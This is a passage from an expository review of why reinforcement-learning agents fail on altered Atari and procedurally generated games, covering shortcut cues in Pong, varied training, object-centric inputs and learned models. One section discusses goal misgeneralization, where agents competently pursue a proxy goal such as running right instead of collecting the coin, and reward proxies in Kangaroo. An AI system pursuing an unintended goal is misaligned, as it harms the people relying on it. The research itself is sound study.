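The clearest case of an agent relying on the wrong cue comes from Pong, a game in which two paddles at the sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found it almost by chance. Their object-based agents, called SCoBots, chose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the agent's and the opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball.

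In Pong, an agent can use the opponent's paddle as a cue to the ball's position, because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation, which would be 100% if one height were an exact linear function of the other, was 99.6%. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so lining it up with the opponent's will usually put it in the ball's way as well. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, and the researchers think this may make the opponent the more reliable cue. During training, the agent would have earned about the same points by following either one.

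A PPO agent that learned from pixels averaged 16.4 points in normal Pong, where a perfect score is 21 and random play gets about −21. When the opponent was made invisible but kept playing, the agent fell to the level of random play, and so did the object-based agent. DQN agents dropped in a similar way. Before the test, saliency maps of the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible things to look at. The maps were accurate, but they didn't show that the agents needed the opponent to find the ball.

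Hiding a paddle also creates a screen that the agent has never seen, and a network can fail on an unfamiliar screen even if it didn't rely on the missing object. The evidence for the shortcut is stronger for the object-based agent, because its decision tree can be read. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its inputs and retrained it, it averaged 17.5 points in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden, so the ball alone was enough to play well. For pixel agents, a better test keeps the opponent visible but makes it stop moving after it returns the ball, so that its height no longer reveals the ball's position. Delfosse and Blüml (2025) describe pixel agents that fail to catch the ball in such a game.

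Agents that fail in these ways may still represent objects. To line up with the opponent's paddle, an agent has to locate that paddle and place its own relative to it, so it is following an object, though the wrong one. The object-based agent is stronger evidence, since it received the exact position of every object and still fell to the level of random play. Hiding or moving something on the screen can reveal which cues an agent's actions depend on, but an agent with an accurate list of objects may still depend on a bad cue. An agent that fails when the paddle is raised may also still detect the paddle. In the two-row example, the filter marks the paddle correctly in either row, and the wrong moves come entirely from the weights after the filter.

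## Does training on varied versions remove the failure?

In the two-row example, the upper-row weights kept their random starting values because the paddle never appeared there during training. In the training-variation explanation, the same reasoning applies to whole policies. Training favours one policy over another only if they earn different rewards in the games the agent plays.

### Two policies that tie in training

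Take the two policies from the geometry example. One waits where the ball usually lands, and the other keeps the paddle under the ball all the way down. Let $J_{\text{usual}}(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy $\pi$ with the paddle at its usual height, and $J_{\text{raised}}(\pi)$ its average score with the paddle raised. If a share $p$ of the training games has a raised paddle, the average training score is

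$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = (1-p)\,J_{\text{usual}}(\pi) + p\,J_{\text{raised}}(\pi)$$

The two policies tie at the usual height, so the first term cancels when one subtracts their scores:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\text{follow}) - J_{\text{train}}(\text{wait}) = p\,\bigl[J_{\text{raised}}(\text{follow}) - J_{\text{raised}}(\text{wait})\bigr]$$

With invented scores, the effect looks like this:

| | Usual height | Raised paddle | Training score, $p = 0$ | Training score, $p = 0.1$ |
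|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ball | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Wait at the usual landing point | 36 | 6 | 36 | 33 |

Standard Breakout has $p = 0$, so the two policies score the same in training, no matter how long training lasts or how badly the waiting policy would do with a raised paddle. If one game in ten had a raised paddle, the following policy would lead by 3 points, and A3C's updates would tend to push the network towards it.

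Reward can't determine which of the two policies an agent learns, so the agent won't necessarily learn the worse one. The outcome depends on which policy is easier for the network to learn and on its starting weights. The Schema Network was presumably also trained with only one paddle height, but it handled Offset Paddle because its rules don't refer to screen height. Training on an unvaried game therefore leads to failure only when something else makes the agent more likely to learn the wrong policy.

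### Unseen versions as a hidden fact

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) make a more general version of the argument in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state contains everything an agent needs to choose well, while in a partially observed one (POMDP), some relevant fact is hidden. They argue that an agent trained on a limited set of versions faces a POMDP when it meets a new version, even if the screen shows everything, because it can't tell which of the many games consistent with its training it is now playing.

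Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it hasn't visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always gives the right enclosure if read correctly. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, peeking would have been better.

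In formal terms, let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent experienced in training, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability of each possible game $\mathcal{M}$ given that experience. Imagine a lottery in which every episode draws a game from this distribution and the agent plays it without knowing which one it got. Ghosh and colleagues call the lottery the epistemic POMDP, written $\mathcal{M}^{po}$, and prove that

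$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\bigl[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\bigr]$$

The left side is a policy's average return in the lottery, and the right side is its expected return in the true game. The two are equal if the prior $P(\mathcal{M})$ matches how likely each game was to begin with. The best policy for unseen versions is therefore the best policy for a game with a hidden fact, and such policies often need memory or deliberate randomness.

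Ghosh and colleagues illustrated this with an image-guessing game. The agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose the training evidence makes one label 80% likely and another 20%, and the game stops after 100 wrong guesses. An agent that always guesses the likelier label loses 20 points on average ($0.2 \times 100$), while one that switches after a wrong guess loses 0.2. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities in proportion to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, and loses 0.8. In their experiment, DQN learned to repeat its first guess. It scored as well in training as agents that changed their guesses, because its first guess there was right.

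A3C's entropy bonus also adds randomness to the agent's actions. But the proofs show that an agent with generic randomness can still do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation.

This result doesn't fit Offset Paddle well. Ghosh and colleagues note that an agent doesn't need to know which game it is in if a single policy is best in every game it might face. Keeping the paddle under the ball works at every height, and the height is visible on the screen, so the simpler argument about tied policies is enough for the raised paddle. A better Breakout example would be a brick in a colour that never appeared in training. The screen wouldn't show whether the brick was worth plus one or minus one, so a good player would hit one and remember the result. An agent that sees only the last four screens would soon lose that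 information.

### What DQN can get from a single version

If training on one version doesn't determine which policy an agent learns, changing the learning method might. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested this on four Atari games. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on each game's default mode, then tested it, without further training, on the other modes Atari had built in. The Breakout variant was mode 12, in which the bricks are invisible until the ball hits them.

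DQN averaged 43.4 points with invisible bricks, compared with 67.6 for DQN trained on that mode from the start. It did much worse in Freeway. In the mode where some cars change speed, it made 15.8 crossings, compared with 29.9 for DQN trained on that mode. In a mode with more and faster vehicles, it made 0.2. The agent was also tested on the other modes every 500,000 frames during training. In two Freeway modes, its score rose and then fell, perhaps because it had begun to refine its play for the default mode at the expense of the others. More training on one version can therefore make an agent worse on others, although the other games didn't show this pattern clearly.

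Farebrother and colleagues then added regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting every detail of its training data. One kind, $\ell_2$ regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss $L$ that training minimises:

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The other, dropout, switches off a random selection of units during training, here 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer. The combination improved zero-shot scores in Freeway, where the mode with changing speeds rose from 15.8 to 20.6, but they had chosen the settings by a search on Freeway. In Breakout it lowered the score from 43.4 to 31.0.

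Regularisation helped more when the agent could keep learning. The table gives the scores on invisible bricks after further training on that mode.

| | After 10 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| DQN from scratch | 17.7 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuned DQN, no regularisation | 11.5 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned DQN, with regularisation | 48.2 | 96.1 |

Without regularisation, the first 10 million frames of fine-tuning cut the agent's score from 43.4 to 11.5, and it ended about level with an agent trained from scratch. With regularisation, it did better than an agent trained from scratch for 100 million frames, which scored 55.2. Gamrian and Goldberg's A3C never gained from fine-tuning, so the benefit depends on how the agent was first trained. Agents still fail zero-shot tests, because even a network with more reusable features needs experience of the new version before it plays well.

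### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) tested the effect of varying the training levels. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could make as many levels as they liked and keep some back for testing.

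They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and, for one group, on an unlimited supply. They used two networks, the three-layer convolutional network that DeepMind used for DQN in 2015 and the deeper one from IMPALA. The coin is the only reward, so each score is the percentage of levels the agent completes, averaged over five training runs.

| Training levels | DQN network, training levels | DQN network, unseen levels | IMPALA network, training levels | IMPALA network, unseen levels |
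|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both kinds of agent were nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. Adding training levels closed this gap without any change to the algorithm or network. This is the best evidence for the training-variation explanation, although it comes from another game.

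The network matters too, but apparently only when the training levels are varied enough. When trained on 100 levels, the deeper network did no better on new levels than the DQN network, but when trained on 4,000 it was 17.5 points ahead.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried simpler remedies on agents trained on 500 levels. Both kinds of regularisation that Farebrother and colleagues used reduced the gap, as did covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Making the agents act more randomly during training helped most. A single extra rectangle had made Gamrian and Goldberg's A3C agent fail. An agent trained with random rectangles might well have ignored it, but the CoinRun tests measured only performance on new levels.

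The follow-up paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), introduced Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. One experiment imitated the usual way of training on Atari by starting every episode at the same level and continuing through the same sequence for as long as the agent survived. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

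The DQN-style network almost completely failed to learn the Procgen games, even with varied levels, and the network A3C used in some of its Atari experiments was even smaller. An agent trained on varied versions of Breakout might therefore need a larger network than Vicarious used. However, changing the paddle's height is a much smaller variation than redrawing a whole level, so the figure of 10,000 Procgen levels is a poor guide to how many paddle heights an agent would need.

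Ghosh and colleagues tested a method based on their theory on four Procgen games. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each one for differing from the group, so that no policy could depend too heavily on its own levels. With 200 training levels, the combined policy did better than PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from. The new method avoided this, so a better algorithm can improve performance on new levels even when training variation is limited.

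### When the levels vary but the coin does not

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right. An agent that ran right and ignored the coin would have completed every level it survived, in both training and testing, so even the score of 98.3 on unseen levels doesn't prove that the agents had learned to collect coins.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The training levels had varied widely, but the position of the coin hadn't, so "get the coin" and "go right" had worked equally well in training.

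When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. The formula for the two Breakout policies suggests why such a small share can be enough. With $p = 0.02$, the right policy leads by only 2% of the gap between the two policies' scores on the changed levels, but this lead is consistent. The 2% also amounts to 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, which is still a lot.

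A second experiment suggests that varying a feature only a little may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in steps. The agent got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. If the same holds for Breakout, training with the paddle a pixel higher or lower might not prepare an agent for a larger shift.

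The researchers also found that the policy and critic of an actor-critic agent can learn different things from the same ambiguous games. When they made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable, the policy kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to its estimates. A3C also has a policy and a critic, so its policy could fail with a raised paddle even if its critic handled the change well.

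### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail on an unfamiliar version of its task. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting sensibly, for example by getting stuck or dying. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts competently but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

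To make the distinction measurable, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is how probable the path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is how probable it would be if the agent were only applying a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

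$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They checked the definition on a small grid. The first probability was millions of times higher for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, while the second was somewhat higher for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and depends on which goals are on the list.

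The failure on Offset Paddle looks more like a loss of competence than goal misgeneralization, which requires a training game varied enough to teach robust skills. Standard Breakout isn't. A3C's score of 0.60 also means it missed many balls, so it had apparently lost the basic skill of the game. But the score isn't decisive, because the waiting policy would also miss balls. That policy moves purposefully to a definite place, and it could be described either as competently pursuing the goal "be where the ball used to land" or as having the right goal and misjudging where the ball will be. The difference between a wrong goal and a lack of competence is clear when the coin and the end of the level are in different places, but much less clear when the error is a few pixels.

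Pong is a clearer case of a wrong goal, because agents there learned to line up with the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### Half Negative Bricks, where the layout did vary

One result in the Vicarious experiment appears to be evidence against the training-variation explanation. In the training game for Half Negative Bricks, the negative bricks were in random positions, so A3C saw many arrangements and had ample opportunity to learn which colours reduced its score. It still scored close to zero in the published test.

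However, the agents saw little variation in training, which lasted 200,000 frames. If each game ran for 1,000 frames, the limit that Kansky and colleagues set for the test, A3C played about 200 games and saw at most about 200 arrangements. Agents in CoinRun needed thousands of levels, though learning which colours to avoid may take fewer examples than learning to cross a level full of obstacles. Kansky and colleagues wrote that they trained both systems "to convergence", but that only partly addresses the concern that training was too short. CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels had also stopped improving, completing over 99% of those levels, and they still failed a third of the new ones, so convergence in training doesn't mean that an agent has learned a rule that carries over.

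The training game also gave A3C little reward for the skill that the test required, which was sending the ball to the positive half of the wall. In training, negative bricks were scattered at random, so both halves usually held a similar mix. Suppose the wall has 100 bricks and each is negative with probability one third, so the average brick is worth 0.33 points. By chance, one half will be slightly better than the other, and an agent that always aimed for the better half would average about 0.41 points a brick. In the test, aiming for the better half raises the average from 0 to 1 point a brick. An agent could score more in training by picking out single positive bricks, but that takes much finer control of the ball.

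So although colour varied in training, a policy that aimed by colour scored nearly the same as one that ignored it, and the result is compatible with the training-variation explanation. The failure may also be goal misgeneralization, since hitting any brick was a fair proxy for the reward in training but a useless one in the test. Langosco and colleagues found the same with an imperfect proxy. In a maze where keys open chests and only opening chests is rewarded, agents trained with few keys still collected all the keys when there were far more than they needed. Telling whether A3C did something similar would require counts of the bricks it hit and the balls it missed. The published score combines the two and differs from the score in the review draft, so the result is weak evidence for any explanation.

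### Varied paddle heights in Breakout

The direct test of the training-variation explanation would be to train a model-free agent on Breakout with many paddle heights and then score it at heights it hadn't seen. Kansky and colleagues trained A3C at only one height, Farebrother and colleagues trained on one mode at a time, and the OpenAI team and Langosco and colleagues used other games. So for Breakout, the case for varied training rests on analogy with CoinRun and the mazes. The analogy is good as far as the mechanism goes, because the problem in each game was a feature that never changed in training.

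More recent work has mostly made it easier to test agents on altered games. Most of the agents that Delfosse and Blüml tested still failed on simplified games after 200 million frames of training on the originals. This adds to the older results by showing that long training on a fixed game doesn't replace variation, even for newer algorithms, but the study doesn't measure what varied training would do. Delfosse and Blüml warn that researchers may start to tune agents to their set of changes, which would make it useless as a test. Anyone who trains on varied versions has the same problem and has to keep some versions out of training for testing, as the CoinRun researchers did with levels.

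*JAXtari* (2026) remakes Atari games, including Breakout, for fast training on modern hardware. Each game comes with ready-made modifications, such as new colours, backgrounds or gameplay, so that researchers can test trained agents under controlled changes. Researchers could also train agents on some modifications of this kind and test them on others. With a remake, unlike Atari's original program, the training versions could include one with a raised paddle.

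## Do object inputs or a learned model of the game remove the failure?

The Schema Network handled the raised paddle after training on a game that never varied, so varied training can't be the only remedy. Unlike A3C, it received a list of objects instead of raw pixels and planned with a learned model of the game. If A3C failed because it couldn't get from pixels to objects, supplying the objects should be enough. A learned model should help even without object inputs if the problem was predicting what would happen next.

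Vicarious's experiment can't separate the effect of object inputs from the effect of a learned model. Its only test of objects without a model was A3C with entity channels, which did somewhat better on Offset Paddle than A3C with images alone but far worse than the Schema Network. Researchers have since tested object inputs on many altered games, but there is much less evidence about learned models.

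### How an agent can receive objects

The simplest method is to blank out everything else on the screen. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, call this Object-Centric Attention via Masking (OCCAM). A detector draws a box around each object, a program erases the background, and an ordinary convolutional network learns to play from the result with PPO. They tried four versions:

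- Object masks keep the original appearance of whatever is inside each box.
- Binary masks fill every box with ones and the rest of the screen with zeros.
- Class masks give each kind of object its own uniform value.
- Planes put each kind of object in a separate image, much like the extra channels that Vicarious gave A3C.

A semantic vector replaces the image with a list of numbers that gives each object's position, size and other properties. A network chooses actions from this list.

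SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents) also work out how the objects relate to one another. Delfosse and colleagues, who used them to uncover the reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong, split the agent's decision into steps:

$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the last few screens, and $\Omega_t$ is the list of objects with their kind, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. $\Gamma_t$ is a set of relations calculated from that list, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one, and $a_t$ is the action. The researchers choose the formulas for the relations in advance. PPO trains a small network to pick actions from $\Gamma_t$, and another procedure converts the network into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, one branch outputs "right" if the signed distance from the skier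 to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

After 20 million frames of training, SCoBots did better than PPO with pixels on five of the nine Atari games tested and about as well on the other four. The researchers helped SCoBots by removing inputs they considered unimportant and adding extra rewards in some games.

### New colours and new gameplay

Delfosse and Blüml tested all of these agents on their altered games. The table gives the Breakout scores, with PPO on ordinary pixels for comparison.

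| Input | Original | Red bricks | Red paddle and ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| Object masks | 216 | 299 | 99 |
| Binary masks | 259 | 278 | 256 |
| Class masks | 222 | 259 | 216 |
| Planes | 371 | 372 | 390 |
| Semantic vector | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| SCoBots | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The red paddle and ball that ruined the pixel agent's play hardly affected most of the object-based agents. The exception was the agent with object masks, which preserve each object's appearance, and it lost a little over half its lead over random play. Object inputs therefore remove most of the failure under colour changes, but much of this robustness comes from the detector. The SCoBots' object extractor reads positions from the console's memory, so colour changes cannot affect it. A detector that had to find the ball in the image might miss a red one.

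A stable score can also be low. SCoBots scored 21 on every version, while the pixel agent IMPALA still scored 76 with the red paddle and ball. Percentage losses don't show how high the scores were, so SCoBots' small average loss across all games is less impressive than it sounds. Only the planes gave a score that was both high and stable. Unequal training may explain some of the differences, since the agents with binary masks and planes trained on 40 million frames and the pixel agent on 200 million.

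Changes to gameplay were much harder for the object-based agents. All of them scored far lower on most of these games, although SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. In Bank Heist, the extra police cars cut their score from 720 to 108, while every pixel agent fell to 0.

When the cars in Freeway stopped, SCoBots improved from 30 crossings to 41, but the agent with the semantic vector fell from 31 to 0, even though both received the position of every car. The relations may have helped SCoBots, because a rule about the distance to the nearest car works whether or not the car is moving. The agents also choose actions differently, so the relations may not fully explain the gap.

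### Why the right objects can still lead to the wrong rule

An agent that knows exactly where the paddle is can still learn a rule that works at only one height. Suppose it wants to move the paddle to the place where the ball will come down. It could calculate that place in either of two ways:

$$x_{\text{meet}} = x_{\text{ball}} + v_x\,\frac{y_{\text{paddle}} - y_{\text{ball}}}{v_y} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{\text{meet}} = x_{\text{ball}} + v_x\,\frac{c - y_{\text{ball}}}{v_y}$$

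$y$ is the distance from the top of the screen, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the ball's sideways and downward speeds, and $c$ is a constant the network learned in training. In standard Breakout the paddle never moves up or down, so $c$ can equal $y_{\text{paddle}}$, and the two rules earn the same reward.

With the paddle at its usual height, both rules give a landing point of 65 for the ball in the earlier example. With the paddle 4 pixels higher, the formula with $y_{\text{paddle}}$ gives the correct 59, but the one with $c$ still gives 65, so the paddle misses. An object list therefore lets an agent learn the right rule but doesn't ensure that it will.

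Giving the agent only relations between objects, such as the horizontal distance between ball and paddle, can prevent it from learning a formula that depends on screen height. But the designer has to leave out the absolute positions, and SCoBots can pass them to the agent alongside the relations.

In Blüml and colleagues' Pong experiments, an object-based agent learned the wrong rule. They trained PPO on normal Pong with each type of input, then tested the agents against a "lazy" opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball, and against an invisible opponent. A perfect score is 21.

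| Input | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.38 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.00 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| Semantic vector | 21 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The agent with the semantic vector lost every point to the lazy opponent, doing worse than the pixel agent. It received the ball's position as input, so it can't have lost because it failed to find the ball.

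Blüml and colleagues explain the masked agents' success partly by the way a convolutional network combines nearby parts of an image. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when it bounces, whereas the opponent is always on the far side of the screen, so the ball is the easier cue. A list of numbers lacks this spatial layout. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the pixel agent also uses a convolutional network, and Pong's background is so plain that masking removes little from it. The margins of error are also wide, and the score for binary masks could lie anywhere from −2 to 20. Blüml and colleagues note that the benefit was inconsistent across games.

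Masking can remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, a game about flying along a river, the masks delete the banks. On the ordinary game, the masked agents scored about 8,000, the same as the pixel agent. On a version called Linear River, they scored between 2,705 and 2,932, while the pixel agent scored 6,689. The masked agents may have memorised the course of a river whose banks they couldn't see.

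Object inputs don't correct a misleading reward either. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys scores more points than climbing to rescue the baby, and SCoBots without guidance scored well without finishing the level. They completed it only after Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the baby.

### Learning relations and carrying them to Pong

SCoBots are given predefined relations. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (Doumas, Puebla and Martin, 2018) describes DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), a system that learns relations such as "right of" from Breakout screens and then uses them to play Pong.

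DORA starts with a simple vision program that finds closed outlines and reports the size, position and colour of each. It then learns relations between objects, without any reward, by repeatedly comparing pairs of them during 250 games of random moves. When two objects differ in horizontal position, for example, the units that represent them compete, and those for the larger value become active first. DORA learns to link this earlier activity to a signal for "more" and the later activity to a signal for "less". Together, these signals give a relation between the objects, and "more" on the horizontal axis amounts to "right of".

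DORA first uses reward when it learns to play. It describes each screen with at most two relations and keeps a table of how well each move has worked in each situation. One rule it learned is to move right if the ball is to the right of the paddle and travelling right.

In Pong the paddle moves up and down. DORA samples the available moves and matches "up" with "right" because both increase the paddle's position along an axis. It then rewrites the rule as "if the ball is above the paddle and travelling up, move up." Doumas and colleagues report that DORA played well in its first game of Pong and could return to Breakout with little difficulty.

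The researchers compared DORA with four neural networks and two human novices. Two of the networks were DQNs that learned from reward, one from the screen and the other from the vision program's output. The other two learned by supervision. For each screen, the researchers gave them the correct move, the one that would line the paddle up with the ball. All four networks matched or beat the people at Breakout but then played Pong badly. After training on Pong, they had lost much of their ability at Breakout.

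The DQN that received objects also failed, which is more evidence that objects alone don't produce transfer. But the comparison favours DORA, which could try out Pong's moves and had a procedure designed to carry rules from one situation to another. The supervised networks received the coordinates of the ball and paddles from four frames, but in Breakout only the horizontal coordinates affected the correct move, so that training could not have taught them which action moves a Pong paddle up. The experiment is therefore better evidence of DORA's abilities than of a deficiency in neural networks.

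Doumas and colleagues didn't test DORA with a raised paddle. It would probably still work, because its rule for Breakout compares horizontal positions and doesn't use the paddle's height.

### Learned models without object lists

Dreamer and MuZero are the best-known agents that learn a model of a game from its screen images. Both compress the screen into an internal state and learn to predict how that state will change. MuZero uses its predictions to search ahead before each move. Dreamer uses them to generate imagined games, trains a policy on those games, and then plays with that policy.

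Nobody appears to have published a zero-shot test of either agent on altered Atari games. Delfosse and Blüml mention that Dreamer's approach improves extrapolation, but they didn't test it. The closest evidence comes from simulated robot control. *VIGOR* (2026) reports that the performance of DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, drops sharply when the camera position, lighting or background changes strongly. Having a learned model therefore did not protect DreamerV3 from changes in appearance. *VIGOR*'s proposed remedy, based on keeping the model's internal state consistent, raised DreamerV3's average zero-shot return by 20.9% on one set of tasks (from 635.3 to 767.8) and by 52.6% on another (from 64.3 to 98.1). The tests changed how a scene looked but not the task, so they provide little evidence about how DreamerV3 would handle a raised paddle.

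A model learned from pixels may not handle a raised paddle well. Such a model is also a neural network, and in standard Breakout it would only have to predict paddle bounces at one height. If its weights are tied to screen positions, the weights it needs for a raised paddle would be as untrained as the upper-row weights in the two-row example, and planning with wrong predictions would produce wrong moves. Even if Dreamer's model handled the change correctly, the policy it had already trained might not.

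The Schema Network avoids this problem because its rules don't refer to screen height, so what it learns from one bounce applies at every height. Gorodetskiy and colleagues' agent, which treats every pixel as an entity, also kept its score when they added a second ball. This suggests that rules without absolute positions matter more than a list of whole objects. Planning also matters because it turns such rules into new actions when the layout changes, but no experiment has separated its effect from that of the rules.

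### What the built-in structure costs

The Schema Network could learn so much from 100,000 frames because its designers had built in many assumptions. Kansky and colleagues assumed a vision system that decides what counts as an entity and finds and tracks each one. They told the network which attributes were positions and limited its rules to a fixed neighbourhood. Every attribute had to be visible, which excludes hidden properties such as bounciness, and every variable had to be binary.

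Kansky and colleagues also assumed that the same situation always has the same outcome. This would cause trouble even in Atari's own Breakout, because of its sticky actions. If the player has been moving right and now chooses "left", the paddle moves left only three times in four, so the learning procedure gets the same input with two different outcomes. They removed such contradictions from their own data, but doing so here would either lose the rule or keep one that is wrong a quarter of the time. A3C doesn't have this problem, because it learns what works on average.

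Perfect vision may be the easiest of these assumptions to give up. Delfosse and colleagues trained a neural version of SCoBots with a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, and it learned about as well as with perfect detection on every game except Kangaroo. Choosing the right relations mattered more for the readable version, which uses decision trees. Without them, the trees did worse on six of the nine games, while the neural version did worse on only one, because a network can compute distances itself. A list of objects also can't capture some things, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

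A3C and DQN need none of this preparation, and one network design works for dozens of games. Blüml and colleagues point out that no single object-based design works across that many games, which is why OCCAM needs only boxes around objects.

### What people already know

Vicarious compared A3C with a person who understands Breakout within seconds, but that person has spent years watching things move, fall and bounce. Kansky and colleagues justify their object-based input partly on the grounds that people see bounded figures against a background. Delfosse and Blüml add that people have rough models of the physical world, know that objects can make one another move, and can guess what other players want. A3C began with random weights and had less than an hour of play. Comparing it with a person or with the Schema Network is therefore partly a comparison of starting points.

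This is a fair defence of A3C's learning method, since a person with no experience of moving objects might do no better after an hour. It is a weaker defence of the trained agent, which still can't do what the person can. It also doesn't clearly support either explanation of the failure. Doumas and colleagues argue that people acquire their richer representations from a wide range of experiences over their lives, which sounds much like varied training, though they accept that some biases may be innate.

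Prior knowledge also has limits. In Delfosse and Blüml's study, the people who played Ms. Pac-Man knew what a wall was, but their scores still fell in the new maze.
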